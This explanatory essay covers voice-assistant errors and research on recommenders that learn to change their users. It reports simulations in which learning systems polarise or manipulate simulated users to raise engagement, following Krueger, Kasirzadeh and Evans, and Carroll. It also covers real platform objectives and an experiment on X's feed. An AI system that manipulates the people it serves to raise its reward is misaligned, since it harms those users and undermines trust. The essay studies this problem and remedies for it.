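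Amazon has said that customers of Alexa+, its new version of Alexa built on language models, make three times as many purchases. Alexa+ could be more persuasive, or it could simply be easier to shop with. The sales figure alone isn't enough to determine what training rewarded. Someone inside the company could investigate by removing purchases from whatever the system learns from, retraining it and checking whether its suggestions change.

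### Waking by accident

The most common complaint about smart speakers is that they listen when nobody has called them. As Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) point out in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, the speakers must process sound constantly to detect the wake word. They studied the privacy risk from false activations, after which a speaker may send a private conversation to a server. They played 134 hours of television near speakers in the United States and Britain, and in some cases found about one false activation an hour (0.95). These results replaced the preliminary findings behind earlier press reports of up to 19 a day.

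The sounds that accidentally wake a speaker are a clue to the cause. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) compared the Amazon Echo's wake words using television programmes and other recorded speech. "Alexa" had 99 accidental triggers, "Computer" 77, "Amazon" 57 and "Echo" 43. A car horn in *The Simpsons* woke "Alexa", and a ringing phone in *New Girl* woke "Amazon", but a collection of recorded noise woke none of the speakers. The number of accidental triggers was similar across categories of material.

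This looks like a detector confusing similar sounds. If the speakers were switching on to gather private information, their activations should depend on what people were talking about, but they depended on how words sounded. Training would not have encouraged eavesdropping either, since it counts every false activation as a mistake. However, people choose the activation threshold, and a company can be held responsible for setting it so that a speaker picks up some private conversations rather than misses some customers' commands.

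### The laugh, the message and the penny

In early 2018, Alexa owners reported that their speakers were laughing for no reason, sometimes at night. Amazon said that Alexa had in rare cases misheard other sounds as "Alexa, laugh". It disabled that phrase, replaced it with the longer "Alexa, can you laugh?", and made Alexa say "Sure, I can laugh" first. This explanation is the company's own, but it fits what the accidental-activation studies found, and Alexa already had a laugh that customers could request. The laughter was an error, and it was unsettling mainly because people take laughter as a sign of a mind.

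A more serious case followed in May 2018, when an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. According to Amazon, the device mistook a word in the conversation for "Alexa" and later words for a request to send a message. Amazon said the device then asked aloud who should receive the message, matched something in the conversation to a name in the contact list, asked for confirmation and mistook another word for "right". The wife said she had heard no such questions. If Amazon's account is correct, the device made four mistakes in a row, which is very unlikely in any one conversation but much less surprising across millions of homes. No part of the system was rewarded in training for sending private conversations to anyone. The confirmation step was a weak safeguard because it relied on the same speech recognition that had already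 failed.

In the "penny challenge" incident of December 2021, a ten-year-old girl in the United States asked Alexa for a challenge, and it told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a socket and touch the exposed prongs with a coin. Her mother was there and stopped it. Alexa had taken the words from a web page about a dangerous craze, and Amazon said it had corrected the error. The speech recognition had worked. The search found a page that matched "challenge", and apparently no later step checked whether the text was safe to read to a child, or whether the page recommended the stunt or warned against it. The answer may even have scored well as a match for the request, which makes the danger a side effect of the search. An injury to the girl would not have improved any score, so there is no sign that the harm was a means to a goal.

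### Who decided to keep the recordings

The legal cases about voice assistants mostly concern what companies did with recordings. In May 2023, the US Justice Department, acting for the Federal Trade Commission, accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and of failing to delete transcripts when parents asked. The commission said the recordings were valuable to Amazon for training Alexa to understand children. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million but denied breaking the law.

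Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement that became public in January 2025, after Siri users complained that Siri had activated by accident and recorded them, and that outsiders had obtained the recordings. Google agreed to a $68 million settlement in a similar case in January 2026. Both companies denied wrongdoing, and neither settlement is a court finding that the claims were true.

In all these cases, a software error may have created the recording, but people decided how long to keep it, who could listen to it and whether to use it for training. A wake-word detector has no influence over how long a company stores a file, so any motive for keeping children's voices was Amazon's.

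### The move to language models

The classic design is being replaced. Amazon (2026) describes Alexa+ as "an entirely new architecture", powered by Amazon's Nova language models and by Anthropic's. Alexa+ has been open to all customers in the United States since February 2026, and can order takeaway food, book a ride or arrange a home repair. But the change is uneven. During early access, Alexa+ had tens of millions of customers, according to Amazon, compared with more than 600 million Alexa devices sold. It reached Japan only on 29 October 2026, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026).

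Google began removing Google Assistant from Android phones and watches on 4 September 2026 in favour of its language model, Gemini, according to Li's *Google Assistant shutting down on Android and Wear OS in September* (2026). Cars with Google's software built in kept the old assistant. Smart speakers whose owners haven't switched can keep it until 2 August 2027, according to Droid Life's *Google Officially Killing Off Nest App and Google Assistant on Home Devices* (2026).

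Apple (2026) announced a rebuilt Siri in June, based on its own family of models, and was adding languages by late October. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* says the new Siri also relies on a custom version of Gemini, which Apple's announcement did not mention. The new Siri needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, and Apple did not at first release it on iPhones and iPads in the European Union or on any of its devices in China. Many people therefore still have the classic Siri.

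Assistants built on language models still use wake words such as "Hey Siri" and can still activate by accident, though the 2020 counts describe older detectors. The explanation for the penny challenge applies less well to these assistants, because a language model can compose its own answer as well as read one out. It can also carry out many kinds of task, which makes these assistants general-purpose systems.

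The findings about self-learning apply to the Alexa of 2019 to 2022 and don't show what Alexa+ learns from. The older system judged success within sessions whose requests came at most 45 seconds apart, whereas Amazon says that conversations with Alexa+ sometimes go on for days. That doesn't mean that training rewards a conversation's effects over days. But if a company trained an assistant on how much people used it over weeks or months, changing their habits could become a way to score well.

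## Why a recommender can gain by changing its users

Recommenders choose much of what people watch and read, so the worry about systems that gain from changing people's habits applies more to them than to voice assistants. Researchers have studied this mainly by building small recommenders and testing them on simulated users.

### Once round the loop

When someone opens a video app, the recommender chooses from millions of videos almost instantly. A fast, rough program first narrows them to perhaps a few hundred *candidates*, such as videos similar to ones the viewer has finished. A slower model then predicts how the viewer would respond to each candidate, and a formula turns the predictions into a score. Suppose a twelve-minute documentary has a 10% chance of a click, a three-minute sketch has a 30% chance, and anyone who clicks watches to the end. The expected viewing time is 1.2 minutes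 for the documentary and 0.9 for the sketch, so a recommender that ranks by expected viewing time puts the documentary higher.

The viewer clicks on something or leaves, and the app logs what it showed and what happened. Engineers later retrain the model on this log, so viewers' responses affect later recommendations. According to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), when a platform temporarily promotes one category of content, the promotion changes people's feeds afterwards only if the next retraining uses their responses to it.

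The log doesn't record why people click. Someone who has always loved horror films leaves the same clicks as someone who came to like them after a month of seeing little else. A recommender can therefore change its users and then adapt to the change, even if nothing in its training rewards changing them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates such a loop with 100 users over 30 steps, repeated 200 times. Its recommender doesn't learn, and follows a fixed rule of showing people content that matches their current opinion. Opinions still move to the extremes, though mixing in more varied content weakens the effect. The rule would be the same whatever happened to people's opinions, so the drift is a side effect, and polarised users are not enough to show that a recommender has the goal of polarising them.

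### When an unpopular video pays

A hypothetical viewer will get ten recommendations. She clicks on football clips 40% of the time and on chess lessons 10% of the time. After the app has shown her three chess lessons, she becomes interested and clicks on chess videos 70% of the time. Ten football clips bring an expected 4 clicks, while three lessons followed by seven chess videos bring 0.3 + 4.9 = 5.2. A myopic recommender, trained only on the next click, keeps recommending football because a football clip is the better choice at each of the first three steps.

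With longer-horizon training, the result depends on the discount factor. The table gives the expected clicks after discounting.

| Discount factor (γ) | Ten football clips | Three chess lessons, then seven chess videos |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 1.79 | 1.66 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 2.93 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.20 |

The lessons give the higher return when γ is about 0.84 or more. Few people would object to a recommender that got someone interested in chess, but the numbers would be the same if the first three videos insulted the viewer's politics and the other seven were angry replies.

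*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) expresses the problem in a formula. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning maximises the expected value of

Σ R_θt (s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Here s_t is the state at time t, a_t is the recommendation, θt is the person's state of mind, and R_θt is the reward the recommendation earns from a person in that state of mind. If earlier recommendations have made the person easier to please, the later rewards are higher, and the sum has no term for the change itself.

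Some companies do train on later effects. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards used at Pinterest, a site for collecting and sharing images. The rewards depend on how deeply people engage later in a session and on signs of negative engagement. They also credit recommendations after which users take up new uses of the site beyond their established interests. In live comparisons, the rewards improved measures of engagement and return visits. Crediting new interests rewards a change in the user, though quite possibly a welcome one.

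### Whether training finds the incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a system's inputs that its own outputs cause. A recommender can cause one by changing what its users like, or by changing who uses it, since people who see little of interest tend to leave.

Such shifts can be good, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicts. They can also do harm without helping the system. Krueger and colleagues mention a medical model that gave asthma patients a low risk from pneumonia because doctors had been treating them more aggressively than other patients. If a hospital had relied on the model and treated them less aggressively, the prediction would have become false.

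A recommender's score can improve when its users change. Suppose engineers train a news recommender to predict clicks accurately. Its accuracy rises if it predicts better, but also if readers who are hard to predict leave. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to drive these readers away *present* if their departure would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would come to drive them away more often than it would by chance, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually drives them away.

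A myopic learner normally gets no information about how its recommendations affect the future audience, so the incentive to change that audience stays hidden. Even if the incentive is revealed, the learner may not pursue it, for instance because it is too hard to predict which articles will make a reader leave. If a recommender has never driven anyone away, its training may have hidden the incentive, or the learner may have been too weak to act on it. In the second case, a stronger model with the same objective could start driving users away.

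To tell these cases apart, Krueger and colleagues designed tests so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive its training reveals. In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, A and B. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the guess for B is above 0.5, A varies less in the next round and becomes easier to predict.

Suppose that both numbers normally have a variance of 1, and that a high guess for B fixes A at zero. Honest guessing then has an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. If the learner always guesses just over 0.5 for B, its error on B rises to about 1.25, but its error on A is zero from the second round onwards, so its total error per round falls to about 1.25.

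Learners trained in the ordinary way passed this test. Ordinary training adjusts each guess to reduce the error in the current round, which moves the guess for B towards zero. The researchers then added an outer loop, *population-based training*, which is normally used to tune how systems learn. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed the test by guessing high for B. A learner that happened to guess high had smaller errors later, so the outer loop copied it. The objective had not changed, and each learner still adjusted itself only to the current round.

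Something similar could happen at a company that trains its recommender to maximise only immediate engagement. If engineers try twenty versions on separate groups of users for a month and keep the one with the most engagement at the end, they favour versions whose early recommendations made people more engaged later. An auditor would need to know how the company chooses between versions as well as what it trains them to maximise.

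Even a discount factor of 0 doesn't always hide the incentive from the learner. In another of the tests, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next round's reward by a full point, so a learner that ignores future rewards should defect. Yet Q-learning with γ at 0 and no outer loop learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 runs out of 30. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated in rounds where it had also cooperated the round before. Rewards were higher in those rounds because of the previous move, but the learner credited the current one. This happened only under special starting conditions, and without them the learner always defected.

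Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step. If a learner makes a sacrifice to improve its situation, another learner gets the benefit, so the outer loop no longer favours the one that made the sacrifice. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, except in a small population with very frequent copying, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

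Context swapping failed in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Putting an article at the top always increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers came back more often if they liked the top article. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience was typically a single type of reader.

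Better predictions alone might have caused the extra change, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with population-based training changed their readers more than the others, and at low accuracy they changed them less. Context swapping did not significantly affect the speed or size of the changes. The researchers believe it doesn't suit this setting, because the audiences become different and the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another. They also call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality", and they built the readers' susceptibility into it.

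### A recommender that learned to polarise

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) objected that these learners were unlike the reinforcement learning that platforms had begun to use. They defined *user tampering* as changing users' preferences or opinions through recommendations to increase long-term engagement.

They analyse it with a *causal influence diagram*, in which squares stand for decisions, circles for other variables, diamonds for rewards, and arrows for influence or information. Their example has two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has the same record for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore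 needs a circle for the user's real interests, which the recommender can't observe. This creates two kinds of path from a recommendation to a reward:

- recommendation → recorded clicks → reward
- recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → reward

The designers want the system to use the first path. The second path gives the system what Kasirzadeh and Evans call an instrumental control incentive on the user's interests, because the recommendation can affect the reward by changing those interests. If such a change would also raise the expected reward, user tampering is *learnable*, though the system may not learn it.

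A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect later preferences. This definition applies the adaptation test to a single causal link, the one from recommendations to later preferences. In the chess example, the three lessons would not change the user's preferences without that link, so the trained recommender would show ten football clips.

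The definition covers changes whether or not they are bad for the user, so the chess lessons count as tampering. It may also cover a myopic recommender, trained only on immediate clicks, that follows its users' tastes. If seeing horror films makes people like them, such a recommender will show more horror than it would if tastes were fixed. A recommender that gives up early clicks to get more later would be better evidence that changing the user is a means to getting clicks.

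Kasirzadeh and Evans found this pattern in their simulation. A Q-learning agent makes 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source, and gets a reward of 1 for every click. Its discount factor is 0.999, so late clicks count almost as much as early ones. It has data on how often it has recommended each source and how many clicks each has received, but not on the user's opinions.

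The simulation has five users. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for centrist and right-wing ones. The "moderate left" user starts at 30% for left-wing articles, 25% for centrist ones and 10% for right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist clicks on 40% of centrist articles and 20% of the rest. When a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies their chance of clicking on articles from their own side by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps that chance at 75%.

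Suppose the factor is always 1.2. If nothing changed the strong left user, 30 left-wing articles would bring an expected 12 clicks. Showing her four right-wing articles first would bring only 0.4 clicks, but it would raise her chance of clicking on left-wing articles to the limit. The other 26 recommendations, all left-wing, would then bring 19.5 clicks, for a total of 19.9.

After training, the agent followed a consistent strategy with the left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles, and the responses revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, even though the user rarely clicked on them. For most of the second half, it showed left-wing articles, which the user was by then more likely to click on. The right-wing users got the reverse. The same phases appeared with four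 users the agent had not encountered in training.

The centrist was the exception, since the agent's recommendations matched that user's initial preferences. No article in this simulation can polarise a centrist, so this user serves as a control. If the agent had simply been prone to showing unpopular articles in the second quarter, it should have shown them to the centrist too.

Tampering wasn't necessary for a good score. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the agent with a crude recommender that chose at random for the first third of the session and then recommended only the source with the best results. The crude recommender earned a similar reward, but repeated training runs still produced the tampering policy. The comparison is imperfect because ten random choices include about three articles from the opposing side on average, so the crude recommender also polarised people by accident, which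 raised its reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation. They based it on social media research in which seeing many posts from the other side often made people more partisan, but they stress that their version is greatly simplified. The experiment shows that if such an effect exists and is strong enough, Q-learning can find and exploit it without anyone programming it to polarise people. It can't show how strong the effect is in real people.

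The choice of learner also limits how far the result generalizes. The study used simple Q-learning because it is guaranteed to approach the best policy in a problem of this kind. The deep networks that platforms use have no such guarantee, so they might settle on a harmless policy even when tampering would score higher.

### More realistic simulated users

More recent simulations use more detailed models of users. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), simulated users can like, dislike or ignore a post. Their opinions affect how long they watch, which in turn affects how much their opinions change.

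*SimUSER* (2025) uses a large language model to simulate users. In one experiment, 50 simulated users saw only action and horror films, then rated 500 films chosen at random. They tended to give higher ratings to those two genres, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The result is useful because nobody had written a rule that exposure increases liking. But the language model may have learned this pattern from its training text, and *SimUSER* states that further validation on other data is needed.

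Real people may also notice what a feed is doing and resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models this with opinions on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour). In one example, a user starts at −1 and keeps getting articles at +1. If she doesn't adjust her behaviour, her opinion settles at a weighted average of her original view and the articles' position. If her original view has a weight of 0.7, she ends up at 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (+1) = −0.4. She can return to −1 by clicking less and less, but that eventually means giving up the platform. Or she can keep using the platform and vary how often she clicks, so that her opinion moves no further than a limit she has chosen. If many users did this, a recommender would gain less from trying to change them.

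The range of assumptions makes it hard to say how often real recommenders would benefit from tampering. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) points out that simulations can explore situations that would be hard to try on a live platform, but that their assumptions may not hold outside the model.

### Penalising changes in preference

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed that companies predict how a recommender will change its users before releasing it. The method learns a model of users from past recommendations and choices, then simulates how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. It also penalizes the recommender during training for causing changes that look suspicious.

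Deciding which changes are suspicious is difficult because people's tastes change anyway. The researchers used two reference points, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. They call the changes under the random recommender "natural" shifts. They then valued the items each user chose by the user's preferences at the time, by the initial preferences and by the natural ones, and added the three values to get a combined score.

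In the simulation, users started with similar preferences. Some other preferences were easier to satisfy because people who held them chose less randomly.

| Recommender | Engagement (current preferences) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
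| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training got the most engagement by pushing users towards one narrow set of preferences. The items users chose had slightly negative value under their initial preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. Adding the penalty to long-horizon training cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05.

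The penalised recommender has a higher combined score partly because the score adds up the three quantities that the recommender was trained to increase. Its loss of engagement is more informative, because it shows that the extra engagement from long-horizon training in this simulation depended on changing users. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the set-up so that the incentive to manipulate preferences would lead a recommender trained with reinforcement learning to do so, and that not all real settings will be like this.

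A real company couldn't observe its users' preferences directly and would have to rely on the learned model. When the researchers trained recommenders on that model alone, the penalised one had a true combined score of 15.52, and the unpenalised one 3.36. The learned model ranked them correctly, but it gave the unpenalised recommender 7.17, more than twice its true score. An audit based on such a model could identify the safer of two recommenders and still badly underestimate the other's harm.

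*Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) applies a similar idea to people who influence one another. It proposes rewarding engagement only to the extent that this doesn't distort opinions, and adds a term to the objective that keeps what people say close to what they believe. The terms need careful balancing. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) shows that when the overall objective loses a mathematical property called positivity, minimising it no longer guarantees that opinions will settle, and there may be no best recommendation.

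### Rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones

In 2021, Tom Everitt and other researchers suggested another remedy, which is to model the user's original opinions and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of the user's actual clicks. If a video makes the user more extreme and she clicks more afterwards, the extra clicks don't increase the reward. The researchers judged this design safe because, in the causal influence diagram, no path leads from the recommendation through the user's changed opinions to the reward.

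Kenton and colleagues found that this depends on where the user model comes from. Companies commonly train such models on logs of past clicks, which already reflect how people react to recommendations. Suppose the anxious viewers in the earlier example also click more. A model trained on their clicks may predict more clicks for alarming videos. The recommender then gets a higher reward for showing those videos, even though its training never involves a live viewer. If alarming videos had calmed people down instead, the logs, predictions and recommendations would all have been different.

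By the adaptation test, the recommender is therefore influencing people in a goal-directed way. The original diagram couldn't show this because it included how a recommendation affects the user but not how users' reactions affect the model that sets the reward. Kenton and colleagues note that Everitt's group probably had in mind a different way of deriving the predicted clicks, which would avoid the problem. But they object that the same diagram fits both versions, so nobody can tell from the diagram alone whether the design is safe.

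Even the safe version has a practical drawback. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics of her own accord. A recommender that relied on a model of her old interests would keep showing her very little politics. Updating the model would solve this, but the new data would also reflect any interests the recommender had caused.

Developers have reason to want user models that respond to change, because these are better stand-ins for real people than fixed profiles. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) tests recommenders on a learned model of users for ten rounds at a time. When the researchers altered a user's history, for instance by turning five-star ratings for a favourite category into one-star ratings, the model's predicted engagement changed too. A recommender trained on this model over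 many rounds could therefore gain by changing the simulated user.

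## What recommenders have done on real platforms

Simulations can't show what recommenders do to real people. People who accuse a feed of manipulation often make three claims without distinguishing them. The first is that the feed changes what its users think or want. The second is that this happens because the company optimises the feed for engagement. The third and strongest is that the system selects content in order to change users so that they engage more. This third claim is plausible only if training rewards a recommendation for what people do later.

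### Which platforms train on later behaviour

Many companies still train recommenders mainly on immediate responses such as clicks, as *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) explains. YouTube is the best-documented exception. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender that learns by REINFORCE, a form of reinforcement learning that makes a recommendation more likely the more reward followed it. The reward reflects what viewers do, such as clicking and watching, added up over 4 to 10 hours.

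The system learns from logs of what earlier recommenders showed, so a video could look good just because they showed it often. To correct for this, training multiplies each logged reward by

π(a | s) / β(a | s)

Here π is the probability that the new recommender would show video a to a viewer in state s, and β is the probability that the older recommenders did. If the older ones showed it 20% of the time and the new one would show it 10% of the time, each logged showing gets a weight of one half. Suppose people often watch for hours after a certain cookery video. Training will favour that video, whether it gave them a taste for cooking or just reached them on a free evening.

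A recommender trained this way could get more reward by changing its viewers, but only if the extra reward came within hours. The deployed recommender was just one of many programs proposing candidates, which a separate model then ranked. In live tests, one improvement to the method raised viewing time by 0.85%. But both groups in each test had recommenders with the same reward, so the tests didn't measure how the longer horizon affected viewers.

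By 2024, YouTube was also using reinforcement learning to rank the candidates. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, report launching their system on the page where people watch videos, and then on the home page and in Shorts. It orders videos by this score:

score = p_click / (p_click + p_leave) × lift

p_click is the chance that a viewer who reaches the video in the list clicks on it, and p_leave is the chance that she gives up on the list at that point. The lift is how much more reward YouTube can expect from her in future, on any of its pages, if she clicks than if she leaves. As an invented example, a science video with a 20% chance of a click, a 10% chance of losing the viewer and a lift of 6 scores 0.67 × 6 = 4. A prank video with a 30% chance of each and a lift of 7 scores only 3.5.

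The formula assumes that future reward depends on what the viewer clicks, so a video gets no credit for its effect on people who ignore it. The agent in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation relied on such an effect when it polarised people with articles they rarely clicked on. YouTube's formula could still favour videos that people click on and that leave them wanting more of the same. The main reward measures people's satisfaction with what they watched, so this is less worrying than if it measured only minutes watched. The first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and adding the viewer's chance of leaving to the formula raised it by another 0.66%.

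The Chinese video company Kuaishou rewards its recommender more directly for habitual use. Cai (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, reports that Kuaishou's app uses reinforcement learning to minimise the time between a person's sessions, so a recommendation earns credit if people open the app again sooner. In 2024, Kuaishou also tested a system that learns the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a streamer. According to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), the test on its live-streaming feed covered more than 20 million users and aimed to increase revenue. The company counted new fans and people who sent gifts. On the short-video feed, the same method raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

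Platforms can also train recommenders on users' later behaviour without reinforcement learning. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest model trained on whether people return to saved images within seven days. In a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. Some systems that do use reinforcement learning, however, don't optimise long-term reward. Matveev and colleagues argue that Kuaishou's OneRec, for example, learns to match an existing ranking model instead.

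Less is public about Meta. Wu and colleagues list it among the companies that rank content by multiplying each predicted response by a weight and adding up the results. The companies then search for the weights that work best. Like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, this search can reward users' later behaviour if the company judges the weights by how much people use the app weeks or months afterwards.

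### What X has published

X, formerly Twitter, released code for its "For you" feed in January 2026. Elon Musk promised to repeat this every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the notes to its May update, X (2026) explains that a neural network predicts how likely the user is to respond to a post in each of 15 ways, including liking it, replying to it, following its author and reporting it. The score is

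Σ weight × P(action)

with negative weights for responses such as blocking or reporting. All 15 are responses to the post itself, so the formula is myopic. But following someone has lasting effects, because that person's posts become candidates for the user's feed from then on. If the weight on following is positive, as seems likely, X's feed favours posts that get people to make a lasting change to what they see.

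The notes give no values for the weights and don't explain how X chose them. Leibniz-HBI, a media research institute in Hamburg, doubts in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that a partial release brings much clarity. An earlier release, in March 2023, also lacked key parameters, but *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, points to a file in which a like counted half as much as a retweet and a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet. If Twitter applied these weights to predicted probabilities, as X does with its current weights, a 2% chance of a reply counted for more than a 100% chance of a like.

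### Seven weeks on X's two feeds

The best evidence that a feed can change people comes from an experiment run on X, without the company's involvement, in the summer of 2023 (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed only accounts they followed. The polling company YouGov recruited active users in the United States, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the study.

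The study was effectively two experiments, because 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and 24% the chronological one. The researchers compared people who switched feeds with people who stayed on the same feed, separately for the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed and the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic one. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals for switching to the algorithmic feed.

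| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

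None of the differences from switching the algorithm off is statistically significant, although that group was three times as large. Gauthier and colleagues also combined related questions into indices. On these indices, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the median opinion to about the 55th percentile. This change is small, but it came after only seven weeks, and X has many millions of users.

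Party allegiance and *affective polarisation* (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other) did not change. Democrats' views hardly changed, so the effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be certain.

The researchers asked some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were about 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

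People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow different accounts, particularly those of conservative activists. This may explain why switching it off had no effect, since posts by activists they had found through the algorithm and followed would still appear in the chronological feed. The researchers checked this by examining what each participant's chronological feed would have contained. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. There had been no such difference before the experiment.

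This explanation is convincing but unproven, since nobody assigned the follows at random. A direct test would be to remove the accounts people had followed because of the algorithm and see whether their opinions moved back. Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed may be more easily swayed by an algorithmic one. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences didn't remove the contrast between switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that personality differences could still contribute to it.

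### The null result from Facebook and Instagram

The best-known earlier experiment took place during the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Guess and colleagues reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) that people used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, with no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

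The Meta result matches what happened on X when people switched the algorithm off. It is weak evidence of how the algorithm affects new users, because nearly everyone in the study had been using it for years and had already chosen friends and pages with its help. As Gauthier and colleagues point out, those earlier choices may also explain why leaving a platform can have effects that changing feeds does not. People who gave up Facebook for a time in 2018 lost contact with the accounts they followed as well as with the algorithm, and they became less polarised.

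Critics have also said that the Meta study depended on the company's cooperation, which limited its independence, and that it didn't test the usual algorithm. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues argued that Meta had taken emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in the algorithmic feed. If so, the study compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual. Studies that don't involve the platform have a similar weakness, since X could also have changed its algorithm during those seven weeks without telling anyone.

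So feeds can change what people think, at least on X in 2023. The Meta result doesn't contradict this, but there is no comparable experiment that switched the algorithm on for Facebook, Instagram, YouTube or TikTok users.

### Is engagement the cause?

The X experiment compared the company's whole algorithm with no algorithm, so it can't show which part of the algorithm moved people's opinions. Optimising for engagement is an obvious candidate, because the posts the algorithm favoured had nearly five times as many likes. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever political content is most engaging, which in this case happened to be conservative. He says the change in attitudes may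 be a by-product. On another platform, or in another country, the same ranking might push people to the left.

Another possible explanation is that staff adjusted the feed for political reasons, in which case the cause would be a human decision rather than engagement. Musk had bought the company less than a year earlier, and critics have accused him of increasing the reach of accounts close to his own views. An earlier study, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, is some evidence against this explanation, because it found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Musk took over. However, that finding doesn't prove that engagement was the cause then, either.

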